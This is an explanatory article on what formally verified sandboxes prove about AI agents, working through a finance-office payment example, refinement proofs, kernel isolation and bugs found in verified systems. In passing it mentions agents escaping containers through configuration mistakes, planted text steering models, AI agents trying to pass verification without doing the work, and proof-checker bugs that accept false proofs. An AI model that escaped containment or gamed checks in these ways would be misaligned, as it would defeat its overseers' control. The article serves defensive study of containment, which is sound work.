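# What a verified sandbox guarantees when the agent inside can persuade humans

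## What is a verified sandbox?

An AI agent is an AI system, usually built on a language model, that produces text and also acts through software tools, for example by reading files, changing records, sending messages or paying bills. A verified sandbox is a layer of software between the agent and everything else, with a mathematical proof that it lets through only the actions a stated policy permits. The proof covers anything the agent might try, so it holds even if the agent is dishonest, poorly trained or capable of causing harm. This is much of the idea's appeal, because nobody can yet prove comparable things about the behaviour of a large language model itself.

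But the agent's text also reaches people, some of whom can change the agent's permissions or act on its advice. A proof about the agent's actions does not cover what these people do. How much this matters depends on what the proof establishes.

### Agents, permissions and sandboxes

A language model on its own only produces text. In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) use "agent" to mean a system that combines a language model with ordinary software that can run external tools. When the model writes a request in the right format, for example naming the payment tool, a payee and an amount, the software reads the request and runs the tool. A company can therefore put its controls between the request and the tool. AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business, argues in *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* that a company should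 treat the model as untrusted and check each request outside the model, because the model can make things up and an attacker can steer it with planted text.

A permission is a rule about which requests may go ahead, with which arguments and under what conditions. Security engineers try to give each program only the permissions its task requires, a principle called least privilege. A sandbox enforces these permissions. The glossary entry *Sandbox*, from the US standards agency NIST, describes a controlled environment that keeps suspect software from "accessing any system resources except those for which the software is authorized". These ideas predate AI. The glossary's example is the Java applet, a small program that web pages used to run on a visitor's computer. *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (2026) attributes the underlying mechanism, a "reference monitor"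 that checks every request before it runs, to work by Anderson in 1972.

The boundary is the interface through which every effect of the agent on the outside should pass. If the agent has another way out, such as an unlisted network connection, the sandbox does not check what the agent does through it.

Companies also leave some decisions to people. Michael and Roesner tried five commercial agents in May and June 2026, and four at least sometimes asked the user to approve actions. An operator is a person who reads the agent's output and has the authority to approve actions, change permissions or act on the agent's advice.

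A verified sandbox is what Moon and Varshney (2026), in *Containment Verification*, call a "containment layer", meaning the layer that is proved correct. They use "sandbox" for the tools beneath it, such as Docker, which confine a program at the operating-system level and which engineers audit but do not prove correct. They recommend using both, because the lower layer limits the damage from faults that the proof does not cover.

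Permission layers for agents are now ordinary products. AWS has offered one to all its customers since March 2026, when it published *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026). Proofs that such a layer works correctly are newer. Michael and Roesner reviewed 21 systems that let users set an agent's permissions, and found none whose enforcement code anyone had proved correct. By then, Moon and Varshney had verified the core loop of PocketFlow, a deliberately small framework for building agents. Shivakumar, Priya and Gao (2026) published a permission system in August, in *Agenra*, and Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026) published another in November, in *LEANGUARD*. Both have a core written in Lean, a programming language that can also check mathematical proofs. *Tether* (2026) also uses Lean, for policies on agents that run arbitrary programs. It runs each proposed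 action in isolation and observes what the action does before applying the policy.

### An agent in the finance office

Suppose a company uses an agent in its finance office. The agent can read the files in one folder, send messages to an operator, and make payments of up to 500 to payees on an approved list. The operator, but not the agent, can approve new payees and raise the limit.

The company commissions a proof of this property: every payment is within the limit and goes to an approved payee. To state it exactly, let *s* be the recorded state of the system at some moment, L(*s*) the limit in force at that moment and A(*s*) the set of payees then on the list. The property is that whenever the sandbox carries out a payment of amount *x* to payee *p* in state *s*,

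*x* ≤ L(*s*) and *p* ∈ A(*s*).

L and A depend on the state because the operator can change them. If L starts at 500 and the operator raises it to 50,000, a later payment of 40,000 satisfies the property.

The company wants to lose no money to fraud, but the proved property doesn't guarantee that. A payment of 480 to an approved supplier satisfies the property even if the invoice is for goods the supplier never sent. A payment of 600 on a genuine invoice violates it, although no fraud is involved. The company chose a payment limit and a list of approved suppliers because it expects them to keep fraud down. They probably do, but the proof doesn't show this.

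Real policies look much like this one. AWS's product documentation page *Understanding Cedar policies* describes a refund tool that only a user named John may use, and only for refunds of $500 or less. A request goes ahead only if a rule expressly permits it.

### Testing and proof

The company could test its sandbox by requesting payments of 499.99, 500, 500.01, 10,000 and a million, to payees on and off the list, and checking that the sandbox refuses the right ones. But suppose the program stores amounts in cents and, because of a programming mistake, compares only the last 32 binary digits of the amount with the limit. It would pass all of these tests and still pay out 42,949,673.96, because the last 32 binary digits of that number of cents equal 100, or 1.00, which is under the limit. Testing every amount would be impractical. If the program stores amounts as 64-digit binary numbers,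 it would take more than 580,000 years at a million tests a second.

A proof treats the amount as an unknown *x* and derives its result from the program's text. For the finance sandbox, it might run as follows. Only one line of the program calls the payment tool. The program reaches that line only when its check has succeeded. When the check has succeeded, *x* is at most L(*s*) and *p* is in A(*s*). So every payment has the property, whatever *x* and *p* were and whatever led the agent to ask for them. This result would be worth little without a companion proof that no request from the agent can alter L or A. With the faulty comparison, the third step fails because the check establishes only that the last 32 digits of *x* are within the limit, which doesn't show that *x* itself is. Software called a proof checker checks each step mechanically and rejects the proof at that point.

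A system's specification is the statement it is proved correct against. A proof covers every case the specification describes, while a test covers only the cases someone tried. Moon and Varshney place statistical assurances between the two, because they extend from the cases tried to similar ones. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, give the example of a self-driving car that covers a million miles without a test driver stepping in. One can infer that the car probably fails less than once in a million miles, but only if conditions stay the same, and other drivers might start to behave more aggressively around such cars. The inference is even weaker when someone is looking for failures. Dalrymple and colleagues note that users got around ChatGPT's precautions within a day of its release, despite months of evaluation beforehand.

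Experiments with verified layers have so far matched the proofs' predictions. Sankar and colleagues gave five language models customer-service tasks in retail, air travel and telecoms. Without the verified guard, the agents carried out at least 33 actions that the formal policy forbids, and with it they carried out none. Proofs used to take too much expert labour for most software. In *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) expect AI coding agents to reduce that labour enough for much more of the infrastructure around AI to be verified.

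### What a proof leaves open

A program can satisfy its specification and still do something its owners did not intend, because the specification was wrong or incomplete. In the AWS refund example, the English rule allows refunds of "$500 or less", but the formal policy permits only amounts below $500, so the system refuses a refund of exactly $500. The error is harmless and makes the policy slightly too strict, but automatic analysis is poorly suited to finding errors of this kind. AWS checks policies for contradictions, such as a rule that applies only to customers who are both gold and platinum members, but a policy can have the wrong number in it without contradicting itself.

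Omissions are probably the larger problem. Sankar and colleagues formalised only the customer-service rules that a check on tool calls could enforce, then used a language model to judge whether each episode broke the full rules in English. It flagged 9.7% of episodes without the guard and 5.6% with it. The judge makes mistakes, so these figures are rough, but some violations are likely to remain when the formal policy covers only part of the written one. Shivakumar and colleagues note that a monitor cannot enforce a rule that is missing from its policy. Even the developers of seL4, an operating-system kernel whose code has had a machine-checked proof since 2009, still test the verified parts to find out whether the specification describes what they meant.

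A proof also depends on a trusted base, which is everything that must be correct for the proof to apply but is not itself proved. seL4's trusted base, as listed in *What the Proofs Assume*, includes the hardware, about 340 lines of low-level code on one type of processor, and about 1,200 lines that start the system up. The seL4 developers regard the list as an achievement because anyone who doubts the system can examine a few small pieces instead of many thousands of lines. An agent's sandbox relies on other assumptions. The guarantee stated by Sankar and colleagues holds if every consequential request passes through the monitor and the monitor's information about accounts, orders and approvals is accurate. The purpose of the design is to keep the AI model out of the trusted base.

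A verified sandbox may rely on people. Some actions in the system of Shivakumar and colleagues need a reviewer's approval. The monitor checks that an approval exists and that nobody has used it before, but the design relies on the reviewer to judge correctly. The finance office similarly relies on its operator. If the operator adds a swindler to the list of approved payees, every later payment still satisfies the proved property, including payments to the swindler.

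### Boundary, content and outcome

The properties we might want an agent to have fall into three kinds. The answer to almost every question about what a verified sandbox guarantees depends on which kind is involved.

| Kind of property | What it concerns | Example from the finance office | What a check requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary property | Actions, their arguments and the recorded state | No payment is above the limit | The request and the sandbox's own records |
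| Content property | What a message means, or does to its reader | No message misleads the operator | An interpretation of the message, and the facts it is about |
| Outcome property | What happens in the world | No money is lost to fraud | Knowledge of what follows from each action |

A sandbox can enforce boundary properties because it has all the information it needs to check them: the payee, the amount, the list and the limit. Moon and Varshney's proof covers only properties of this kind, and they expressly exclude truthfulness, non-deception and non-manipulation.

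Messages have boundary properties that a sandbox could provably enforce, such as a limit of ten messages a day, each under 200 words and addressed only to the operator. All ten might still be lies, and ruling that out would require a definition of lying that a program can check. Dalrymple and colleagues explain why such definitions are hard to write. For example, a rule that a chatbot must never give harmful advice is hard to specify because "harm" has borderline cases, and because whether advice does harm depends on countless facts about the person who follows it and their situation. The rule could instead forbid advice the Chatbot *believes* to be harmful, but checking that would require a reliable way to read beliefs out of a neural network.

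Verifying outcome properties requires a description of the world outside the sandbox, which the sandbox does not have. The sandbox can establish that 480 went to an approved supplier, but not that the supplier will then ship the goods. Dalrymple and colleagues similarly argue that without a mathematical description of the world, one can verify how a system's outputs relate to its inputs, but not how they relate to outcomes.

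Guaranteed safe AI is a family of proposals that would supply the missing description. Its three components are a world model, which describes mathematically how the AI system affects the outside world; a safety specification, which describes which effects are acceptable; and a verifier, which produces an auditable proof that the system meets the specification according to the world model. The proof may bound the probability of harm instead of ruling harm out. For the finance office, a world model that supported the claim "no money is lost to fraud" would have to cover suppliers, invoices and the people who forge them. It would also have to cover the operator, including what the operator does after reading a message from the agent.

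## What can be proved about an agent that nobody trusts?

The proof behind a verified sandbox has to hold whatever the agent tries. In May 2026, Moon and Varshney turned this idea into a general theorem and a working example, calling the approach "containment verification". They compare it to the control rods of a nuclear reactor, which drop under gravity when active control fails, whatever the cause.

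### An agent that may do anything

To verify a program, an engineer usually has to make assumptions about each outside component the program calls. If a payment program looks up an exchange rate, for example, the proof may assume that the rate is above zero. Nobody can justify such assumptions about a language model, but a technique called havoc semantics removes the need for them. The verification software treats the agent as a procedure with no body, which may return any value of its declared type. It accepts a proof about the surrounding program only if the proof holds for every such value.

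Moon and Varshney wrote their proof in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. The proof models the agent as one procedure that returns an "Action", a type that lists the kinds of request the framework accepts. For the finance office, the type might have three cases: read the file at some path, send the operator some text, or pay some amount to some payee. The proof then has to cover every sequence of these requests, including a payment of 480 to a supplier, a payment of a trillion to a stranger, and ten thousand requests for the same file.

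Ordinary software reads the language model's text and turns it into an Action. The proof assumes only that this software produces a value of the right type. If it misreads 50 as 5,000, the sandbox receives a request for 5,000, which the proof covers.

### Comparing the software with a simpler machine

Real sandbox software is so detailed that a direct proof would be long and hard to check against what the company wants. Moon and Varshney therefore use two machines. One is an abstract model, simple enough for a person to see what it permits, and the other describes how the software operates. They prove that the model is safe, and then that the software does only what the model can also do, which is called refinement.

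Each machine works in steps. In each step it takes an action *a* from the agent, moves from its current state to a new one, and emits an event, such as a payment. A refusal is an event with no outside effect. Each machine has at least one possible response to every action in every state. The policy is a condition on steps, and it can refer to the state before, the action, the event and the state after. P is the policy for the model, and Q is the policy for the software.

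Write *m* ~ *c* when a model state *m* and a software state *c* represent the same situation, and *e* ≈ *f* when a model event *e* and a software event *f* represent the same effect. The software refines the model if three conditions hold:

- R1 (start): the two starting states match, so *m*₀ ~ *c*₀.
- R2 (step): suppose *m* ~ *c*, and on action *a* the software can move from *c* to *c*′ and emit *f*. Then on the same action the model can move from *m* to some *m*′ and emit some *e*, with *m*′ ~ *c*′ and *e* ≈ *f*.
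- R3 (policy): for every pair of steps matched in this way, if P(*m*, *a*, *e*, *m*′) holds then Q(*c*, *a*, *f*, *c*′) holds.

The soundness theorem has two premises: the software refines the model, and every step of the model satisfies P, whatever sequence of actions it receives. Together they imply that every step of the software satisfies Q, whatever strategy the agent follows.

The proof is by induction. Under any strategy, any run of the software passes through states *c*₀, *c*₁, *c*₂, … as the agent issues actions *a*₀, *a*₁, *a*₂, …. By R1, the model can start in a matching state *m*₀. If the two machines have matched up to *m*ᵢ ~ *c*ᵢ and the software takes its next step on action *a*ᵢ, then by R2 the model has a matching step on the same action, which ends in a state *m*ᵢ₊₁ ~ *c*ᵢ₊₁. Repeating this builds a complete run of the model on the same actions the agent chose. By the first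 premise, every step of that run satisfies P, so by R3 every matching step of the software satisfies Q.

The argument does not depend on why the agent chose *a*ᵢ, because the model has to be safe on every sequence of actions, including this one.

### From events to effects

The theorem concerns events in a mathematical description. To reach conclusions about a real bank account, Moon and Varshney add a corollary that if every externally visible effect of the running system corresponds to an event in the description, then every such effect satisfies the policy. This condition is the assumption of effect exclusivity, meaning that the agent can affect the outside only through the boundary. Dafny doesn't prove this assumption, whose truth depends on how engineers have set up the computers, networks and passwords around the agent.

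*Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026), a later proposal for binding agents to provable commitments, states in more detail what such an assumption requires. First, the agent may not change the world or the system's state except through approved requests, whether by using files, network connections, shared memory or messages to other programs. Second, each tool may receive from the agent only the input fixed when the tool is called. Third, nothing the agent does while a tool runs may affect the result. In the finance office, the second requirement prevents the agent from changing an amount after the sandbox has checked it.

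None of this requires the agent to cooperate. According to *Proof-Carrying Contracts*, the usual way to meet the assumption is to run the agent in a container or a lightweight virtual machine. The agent gets no network route, except perhaps to the company that hosts its language model, and no access to the files, memory or credentials of the software that checks and runs its requests.

Moon and Varshney list three ways a deployed system could still fail. The refinement proof might not go through, which Dafny detects. An effect might also bypass the modelled events, or the policy might not express what its owners wanted, and Dafny detects neither of these.

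### The theorem applied to payments

In the finance office, the model needs to store only the limit L and the list of approved payees A. When the agent asks to pay *x* to *p*, the model emits a payment if *x* ≤ L and *p* ∈ A, and a refusal otherwise. The policy P requires every payment event to meet those two conditions. The first premise of the theorem is easy to prove because the model emits a payment only when both hold.

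The software is more complicated than the model. It keeps the limit in cents in a database, looks up payees by account number and sends orders to a bank. A software state matches a model state if the stored limit is 100 times L and the stored accounts are exactly those of the payees in A. A bank order for *n* cents matches a model payment of *n*/100 to the same payee. R1 then requires the software to start with the right limit and list. R2 requires it to pay only when the model could make a matching payment. R3 requires that a payment within the model's limit matches an order within the stored limit, which follows from the conversion to cents.

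The faulty program described earlier, which compares only the last 32 binary digits of the amount with the limit, fails at R2:

| Request, to an approved supplier | Model | Correct software | Faulty software |
|---|---|---|---|
| 480 | Pays 480 | Orders 48,000 cents | Orders 48,000 cents |
| 600 | Refuses | Refuses | Refuses |
| 42,949,673.96 | Refuses | Refuses | Orders 4,294,967,396 cents |

In the last row, the faulty software emits a bank order where the model allows only a refusal. No model event matches the order, so R2 cannot be proved, and Dafny would reject any attempted proof.

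In Moon and Varshney's model, all actions come from the agent, but in the finance office the operator can also change L and A. One solution is to add the operator's commands to the set of actions, mark each action with its origin, and prove the policy for every sequence of requests and commands. The companion result, that no request from the agent changes L or A, then becomes a second policy. The trusted base must also include the log-in system that distinguishes the operator from the agent. The proof allows the operator to issue any command at any time, much as it allows the agent to make any request.

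### A verified agent framework

Moon and Varshney applied the theorem to PocketFlow, whose original version is about 100 lines long. A PocketFlow agent is a graph of processing steps, and the action each step returns determines which step runs next. PocketFlow has the same basic loop as larger frameworks such as LangChain. The verified version accepts four kinds of action.

Moon and Varshney proved that the sandbox enforces three policies. The agent can read files only inside its workspace folder, call only tools on an approved list, and take no more than a set number of steps, so it can't loop forever. Dafny then translated the verified program into Python, the language it runs in. Moon and Varshney also tested the Python version with a mixture of permitted and forbidden actions, and it recorded only permitted events. This test was useful because their formal description leaves out some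 features of a running program, including timing and several processes running at once.

Moon and Varshney had two Claude models write the specifications and proofs. In a seven-stage process, the models read the framework's code, drafted the abstract model, wrote the refinement proof and repaired it when Dafny rejected it. Moon and Varshney tried this in four runs on two test agents, one that reads files and one that looks up documents before it answers. Dafny accepted every final proof, taking 1.2 to 2.5 seconds for each path through the framework. Each run used 1.6 to 3.4 million tokens, the word fragments that language models process.

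AI models can write proofs about the containment of AI models without circularity, because a correct proof checker rejects a wrong proof, whoever wrote it. *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (2026), which applies the same division of labour to other software, assumes that its AI agents may be wrong or may try to pass verification without doing the work. It relies on the proof checker, some supporting tools and human review of the specifications. The review matters because a proof checker can't determine whether a specification is useful. In one of Moon and Varshney's configurations, part of the specification was true only because it checked nothing.

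Moon and Varshney hid the existing code from the stage that wrote the safety policy, to keep the models from describing that code and presenting the description as a policy. They also ran tests in which a deliberately damaged proof had to fail.

### Do better agents weaken the guarantee?

In the theorem, a strategy is any function that takes the history so far and returns the next action. A ten-line script, a person at a keyboard and a superintelligent AI would each follow such a function. If an agent acts partly at random, fixing its random draws gives an ordinary strategy. The theorem covers every such strategy, so replacing the agent with a more capable one can't produce a run that the proof doesn't cover.

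Unlike evidence about the agent itself, a proof about the sandbox still holds after the agent is upgraded, provided that the sandbox and its interface stay the same. A company that trusts an agent because it behaved well in tests has to reassess it after every upgrade.

Moon and Varshney go further and argue that the theorem's remaining condition, that the formal description matches the running software, also doesn't weaken as agents become more capable. This is true in that the code does not change when the agent does. But a gap in the isolation around the agent does no damage until an agent finds it, and more capable agents are likely to find more gaps. *Airlock* (2026), a design for containing agents that turn against their operators, reports that agents have already used configuration mistakes and software bugs to escape from containers and virtual machines. Greater capability therefore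 leaves the theorem intact but makes effect exclusivity harder to ensure. It may also let the agent achieve more, for good or ill, with the actions the policy permits.

### Narrow and wide interfaces

The theorem holds for any set of actions, but its value depends on what those actions can do. Suppose the finance office gives its agent a fourth kind of action, which runs any command in a shell. A shell is a program that carries out typed commands and can start other programs. The company could still prove that the agent runs commands only through this action. But if the computer that runs them has a network connection and the bank's credentials, the agent may be able to pay someone without using the payment action. The limit of 500 would then apply only to payments made through the payment action.

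Moon and Varshney conclude that the strength of the guarantee depends on how narrow the designers make the interface. A request that the interface can't express can't succeed, however clever the plan behind it. They have shown the method works for four kinds of action, and they regard interfaces with dozens as the next engineering test, since each new kind adds cases to the proof.

The number of actions is only a rough guide to width, because a hundred actions with tightly restricted arguments could give an agent less freedom than one shell command.

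Narrow interfaces can also make agents less useful by preventing them from writing and running programs. *Language-Based Agent Control* (Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova, 2026) gives the example of an agent that compiles bibliographies and may write only entries that come from DBLP, a database of computer-science publications. If the agent can run arbitrary code, it can write an invented entry straight to the file. If its only tool fetches an entry and writes it in one step, it can't invent entries, but it also can't write a short program to sort the results by year.

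They have the agent write its programs in Haskell, a language whose types record what outside effects a program can have. A DBLP entry has a special type, and the agent's code can create a value of that type only by fetching an entry from the database. The approved function for writing to a file accepts only values of this type. Before a program runs, the type checker rejects it if it contains any other way to write to a file. The agent can still sort, filter and calculate.

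Zhou and colleagues prove that if the language enforces a property for every program that passes the type checker, the property holds for the whole agent system. On AgentDojo, a set of test tasks for agents under attack, their system completed more tasks than earlier systems such as CaMeL. So a company can sometimes widen the interface without giving up the guarantee. But the type checker also rejects harmless programs, such as one that uses the ordinary file-writing function to save a genuine entry.

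### Isolation one layer down

Effect exclusivity depends on the software beneath the sandbox. The agent must not be able to alter the sandbox's memory, read the bank credentials the sandbox holds, or reach the network by another route. An operating system or hypervisor (software that lets several virtual machines share one computer) is supposed to prevent all three. Two such systems now have substantial proofs of isolation.

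The older of the two is the seL4 kernel. Its developers proved in 2009 that its code does what its specification says, in 2011 that programs can't modify data without authorisation, and in 2013 that they can't learn information without authorisation. In *seL4*, Murray, Matichuk and colleagues describe the 2013 proof, which covers all 8,830 lines of the kernel's C code. They assume that all programs running on the kernel are malicious and work together, and that the attacker knows the whole system's code and configuration. Havoc semantics makes the same kind of assumption about an agent.

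The method is similar too. The 2009 proof, which took about 25 person-years, showed that every behaviour of the C code is also a behaviour of an abstract specification. Murray and colleagues could then prove their security property for the simpler specification and infer that it also holds for the code. They estimate that this reduced the work about tenfold.

That security property is a form of non-interference, which roughly means that what one part of a system does or contains makes no difference to what another part can observe. The notation *s* ~ *t* means that an observer can't tell states *s* and *t* of the system apart. More exactly, non-interference requires that if *s* ~ *t* and the system takes the same step from each, the observer can't tell the resulting states apart either. By induction, this holds after any number of steps.

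Amazon Science's *EC2's formally verified "isolation engine" provides mathematical assurance of virtual-machine isolation* gives a small example of a violation of non-interference. Two machines each have one public and one private storage slot. Their public slots hold the same value and their private slots hold different ones, so an observer who sees only the public slots can't tell the machines apart. A program on each machine then writes a 1 to the public slot only if the private slot holds a particular value. Now the public slots differ, and the observer can infer something about the private values. In the finance office, non-interference would mean that changing a salary in a separate payroll system changes nothing the agent can see.

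seL4's developers report no functional defects in the verified code since 2009, after more than 15 years of testing and use, although they have found some in unverified parts. The guarantee has conditions. The system must start in a configuration that actually separates the programs. Hardware devices that write directly to memory must be absent or well behaved, because they could overwrite the kernel. And the confidentiality proof doesn't cover information that leaks through timing. Murray and colleagues doubt that anyone can fully eliminate such leaks on modern hardware.

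The newer system is the Nitro Isolation Engine, which separates customers' virtual machines in Amazon's cloud. When AWS announced it in December 2025, its proofs and models totaled about 260,000 lines (Mulligan, 2025, *Nitro Isolation Engine*). They had grown to 330,000 lines when AWS made the engine generally available on servers with its Graviton5 processors. Amazon Science describes the hypervisor that contains the engine as the first formally verified one in a commercial cloud.

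AWS made the proof manageable by moving the isolation code out of the main hypervisor into a small component. The hypervisor still controls when a virtual machine is created and how much memory it gets, but for any operation that touches a customer's data, it must send a request to the component, which checks the request and carries it out. The engineers proved that one virtual machine's private state stays hidden from others, apart from permitted disclosures, and that operations on one machine don't alter another's private state.

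The proof is not yet complete. In a 2026 conference talk, Chong, Dockins and colleagues list the core calls that manage virtual machines among the verified parts, and the management of attached devices among the parts still to be verified. Saidi adds in *AWS Nitro Isolation Engine* that the proofs assume the compiler and hardware are correct.

A company that runs its agent on such a system can rely on a theorem for part of effect exclusivity instead of assuming all of it. It still has to decide which connections to allow, because an isolation engine enforces only the separation that the company specifies. If the company gives the agent's virtual machine an open internet connection, the isolation proof still holds, but effect exclusivity is false.

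*Airlock* aims to keep policy controls and audit logs working even if an agent takes over both its sandbox and the operating system beneath it. It relies on hardware-backed isolation with a small trusted base. This is a sensible direction for agents that are good at finding software bugs, because less software has to be free of them.

### The undecidability objection

Some critics argue that no proof could guarantee the containment of a sufficiently advanced AI, because of a limit on what computers can work out about programs. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that the halting problem is undecidable, meaning that no program can correctly determine, for every program and input, whether that program will eventually stop. Rice's theorem, from 1953, extends this result to every property of what programs compute that some programs have and others lack.

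*Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) applies the halting problem to AI. It calls a superintelligent machine containable if some control strategy stops it from acting whenever its program would harm humans, and lets it act otherwise. Such a strategy needs a procedure that predicts whether a given program will do harm on a given input. This procedure would solve the halting problem, which is impossible. For any program T, we can write a new program that first runs T in isolation from the world and then harms someone. The new program does harm if and only if T halts, so the procedure could be used to determine whether T halts.

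The argument is valid, but a verified sandbox doesn't need the procedure that the argument rules out. Suppose the agent in the finance office is a program of this kind, which runs T and, if T stops, requests a payment of 10,000 to a swindler. Nobody has a general method for predicting whether the request will ever come, but if it does, the sandbox compares 10,000 with the limit and refuses the payment.

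The sandbox is also not a control strategy in Alfonseca and colleagues' sense, because it doesn't separate harmful actions from harmless ones exactly. It blocks a payment of 600 for a genuine invoice and allows a payment of 480 for a fraudulent one. Their theorem shows that no strategy can separate harmful from harmless perfectly for all programs, but it is still possible to enforce a simpler rule and prove that the enforcement works.

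Alfonseca and colleagues consider formal verification but dismiss it for this purpose because it works only on restricted classes of programs, whereas a superintelligence could run any program. This is a good objection to verifying the superintelligence itself, but containment verification applies to the sandbox, which engineers can keep as restricted as they like.

*Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge, points out that Pythagoras' theorem is provable even though no procedure can prove or disprove every mathematical statement. Similarly, engineers regularly prove things about particular programs even though no procedure can verify every program. CSER adds that people could build an AI that doesn't run arbitrary programs. That looks less promising now that many agents write and run code as part of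 their work, but a proof about the sandbox doesn't depend on restricting the agent in this way.

Advocates of provably safe AI similarly argue that engineers can design a system so that its safety is provable. If they can't prove one version of the sandbox safe, they can simplify it until they can. AWS did much the same when it separated the isolation engine from the rest of its hypervisor.

*Limitations on Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence* (Panigrahy and Sharan, 2025) proves that no AI system can be safe, trusted and an artificial general intelligence (AGI) all at once. The paper defines a system as safe if it never makes a false claim, though it may decline to answer, and as trusted if people assume that it is safe. It defines an AGI as a system that has some chance of solving every problem for which a human has a provably correct solution.

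In its simplest form, Panigrahy and Sharan's proof uses a program that queries the AI about whether the program itself will stop. If the AI answers yes, the program loops forever, so a safe AI can't answer yes. The program therefore stops. Anyone who trusts the AI to be safe can prove that the program stops, but the AI can't give that answer. The result limits what a perfectly truthful AI can say. A verified sandbox does not assume that the agent is truthful, so an AGI in their sense could run inside one without contradicting the theorem.

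*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) proves that no algorithm can determine in general whether an AI system that rewrites itself will keep a safety property after its next modification. It also argues that a second AI can't solve the problem by supervising the first, because a supervisor able to understand a general AI would be just as hard to verify.

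Havoc semantics largely avoids both difficulties. An agent that rewrites itself between two requests still produces a sequence of actions, and the proof covers every sequence. The sandbox doesn't have to understand the agent, so it need not be as sophisticated as the agent. It does have to be isolated so that the agent can't rewrite it. Gumbau Mezquita accepts that his theorem on self-modification need not apply when a rigid monitor restricts the changes a system can make. He regards this as a sacrifice of generality, and a monitor with a simple vocabulary can indeed enforce only the rules that the vocabulary can express.

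Undecidability becomes a practical problem when the interface is wide. Suppose the finance agent can submit any program to run with access to the payment tool, and the sandbox must decide beforehand whether the program will ever pay more than 500. By Rice's theorem, no check can answer this correctly for every program. The company can refuse all such programs, accept only those that pass a stricter test like the one Zhou and colleagues use, or let the program run and check each payment. The last option puts the boundary back at the payment tool, where the sandbox only has to compare two numbers and look up a name.

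## How have verified systems failed in practice?

The containment theorem covers every possible agent, but it applies in practice only if the formal description matches the running sandbox and the policy expresses what the company meant. Verified software has been around long enough to provide evidence of how these conditions fail. In the finance office, the proved property might not be the one the company wanted. An unverified component, such as the code that sends orders to the bank, might contain a mistake. Or the computer might behave in a way the proof doesn't model, such as running out of memory.

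### Bugs in the unproved parts

Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, searched for bugs in three research systems, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. Each system keeps copies of data on several computers, with a machine-checked proof about how the copies stay consistent. Over more than eight months, Fonseca and colleagues read the code and tested the systems under awkward conditions, such as duplicated network packets and half-finished writes to disk. They found 16 bugs:

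| System | Code connecting the verified program to the outside | Specification | Verification tools | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IronFleet | 0 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Verdi | 8 | 0 | 0 | 8 |
| Chapar | 3 | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| Total | 11 | 2 | 3 | 16 |

The researchers found no bugs in the verified systems' protocols, the intricate algorithms that coordinate each system's copies and that the proofs mainly covered. One year of bug reports for four unverified systems in real use included 12 protocol bugs. The unverified systems are larger and have many more users, so the totals aren't comparable, but the absence of protocol bugs in the verified systems is good evidence that the proofs worked.

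Most of the bugs were in the "shim layer", the unproved code that connects a verified program to the network and the disk. For example, when a Verdi server restarted and couldn't open its file of saved data, the shim treated the file as nonexistent, so the server answered requests as if it had no data from before the restart. If the finance sandbox's shim made a similar mistake and loaded an old list of approved payees, the verified check would still work as proved, but it would compare each payee with the old list.

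Nine of the 11 shim bugs could make a server crash or hang, and five could make it produce wrong results (three could do both). For a sandbox, wrong results are usually worse. If the finance sandbox crashes and no payments go out until someone restarts it, the payment policy still holds.

The faulty interface code, or shim, was typically only a few hundred lines long, a tiny fraction of what the proofs assumed to be correct. IronFleet, which had the fewest unverified components, had no shim bugs. Both findings favour keeping the unproved code around a sandbox small and testing it heavily.

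Research on compilers, the programs that translate source code into machine code, shows the same pattern. For *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (2011), Yang, Chen and colleagues spent three years feeding randomly generated programs to compilers and reported more than 325 bugs. They tested 11 compilers, including CompCert, which is partly verified. Fonseca and colleagues attribute 11 of the bugs to CompCert. But Yang and colleagues, quoted in *a clever way to find compiler bugs* (2019), report that CompCert had none of the middle-stage bugs they found in every other compiler. By early 2011, its development version was the only compiler they had tested in which they could find no wrong translations, despite spending about six years of processor time on the search.

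AI agents can now search verified programs for bugs. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes a test of lean-zip, a file-compression program that ten AI agents had written and proved correct in Lean. The tester removed the theorems and documentation so that the Claude agent wouldn't give up early because it knew the code was verified. Over about 19 hours, the agent ran the program more than 105 million times on generated files and found no memory errors in the verified code.

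The search did find two bugs outside the verified code. A malformed file could crash lean-zip's archive reader, which nobody had verified. The other was a memory error in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that compiled Lean programs rely on, and it affected every version of Lean 4 up to that point. Lean's April 2026 release notes list a fix. The search was mainly for crashes and memory errors, so it is weak evidence about whether lean-zip's specification was right.

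### Mistakes in the proof tools

The software that checks proofs can also be wrong. One of the IronFleet bugs was in a tool that ran the verifier on each file and read its output. If the prover crashed, the tool missed the error message and reported that the program had passed, even if the program was incorrect. This matters for agent sandboxes because Moon and Varshney's proof follows IronFleet's method and uses the same verifier, Dafny. Their trusted base includes Dafny's verifier and compiler and a small piece of code that passes the agent's actions to the verified program.

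Dafny in turn relies on a solver called Z3. Roughly, Z3 searches for a case in which the program violates its specification. If it finds one, it can supply an example for someone to check. If it reports that none exists, there is nothing to inspect, so a wrong report can lead Dafny to accept a faulty program as verified. *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* reports errors of this kind in five solvers, including Z3, and errors in three programs that check solvers' proofs. None of the solver errors affected the queries the project relied on.

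*AlgoVeri* (2026), a set of test problems for AI systems that write verified code, contrasts Dafny's large trusted base with that of Lean, where a small program called the kernel checks every proof. A small kernel is easier to examine, but Lean's has had bugs too. Between July and September 2026, Lean's developers fixed five bugs that made it possible to prove false statements, and AI models helped find all five.

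The best-known case began on 25 July, when Ramana Kumar published a supposed disproof, produced with AI assistance, of the Collatz conjecture, a famous statement about whole numbers. According to Openwall (2026), which hosts a security mailing list, both Lean's kernel and an independent checker, Nanoda, accepted it. The two programs didn't share a bug, but one proof could exploit a different bug in each (Lean release notes, 28 July 2026). A second checker therefore helps more against accidental errors than against someone trying to fool both.

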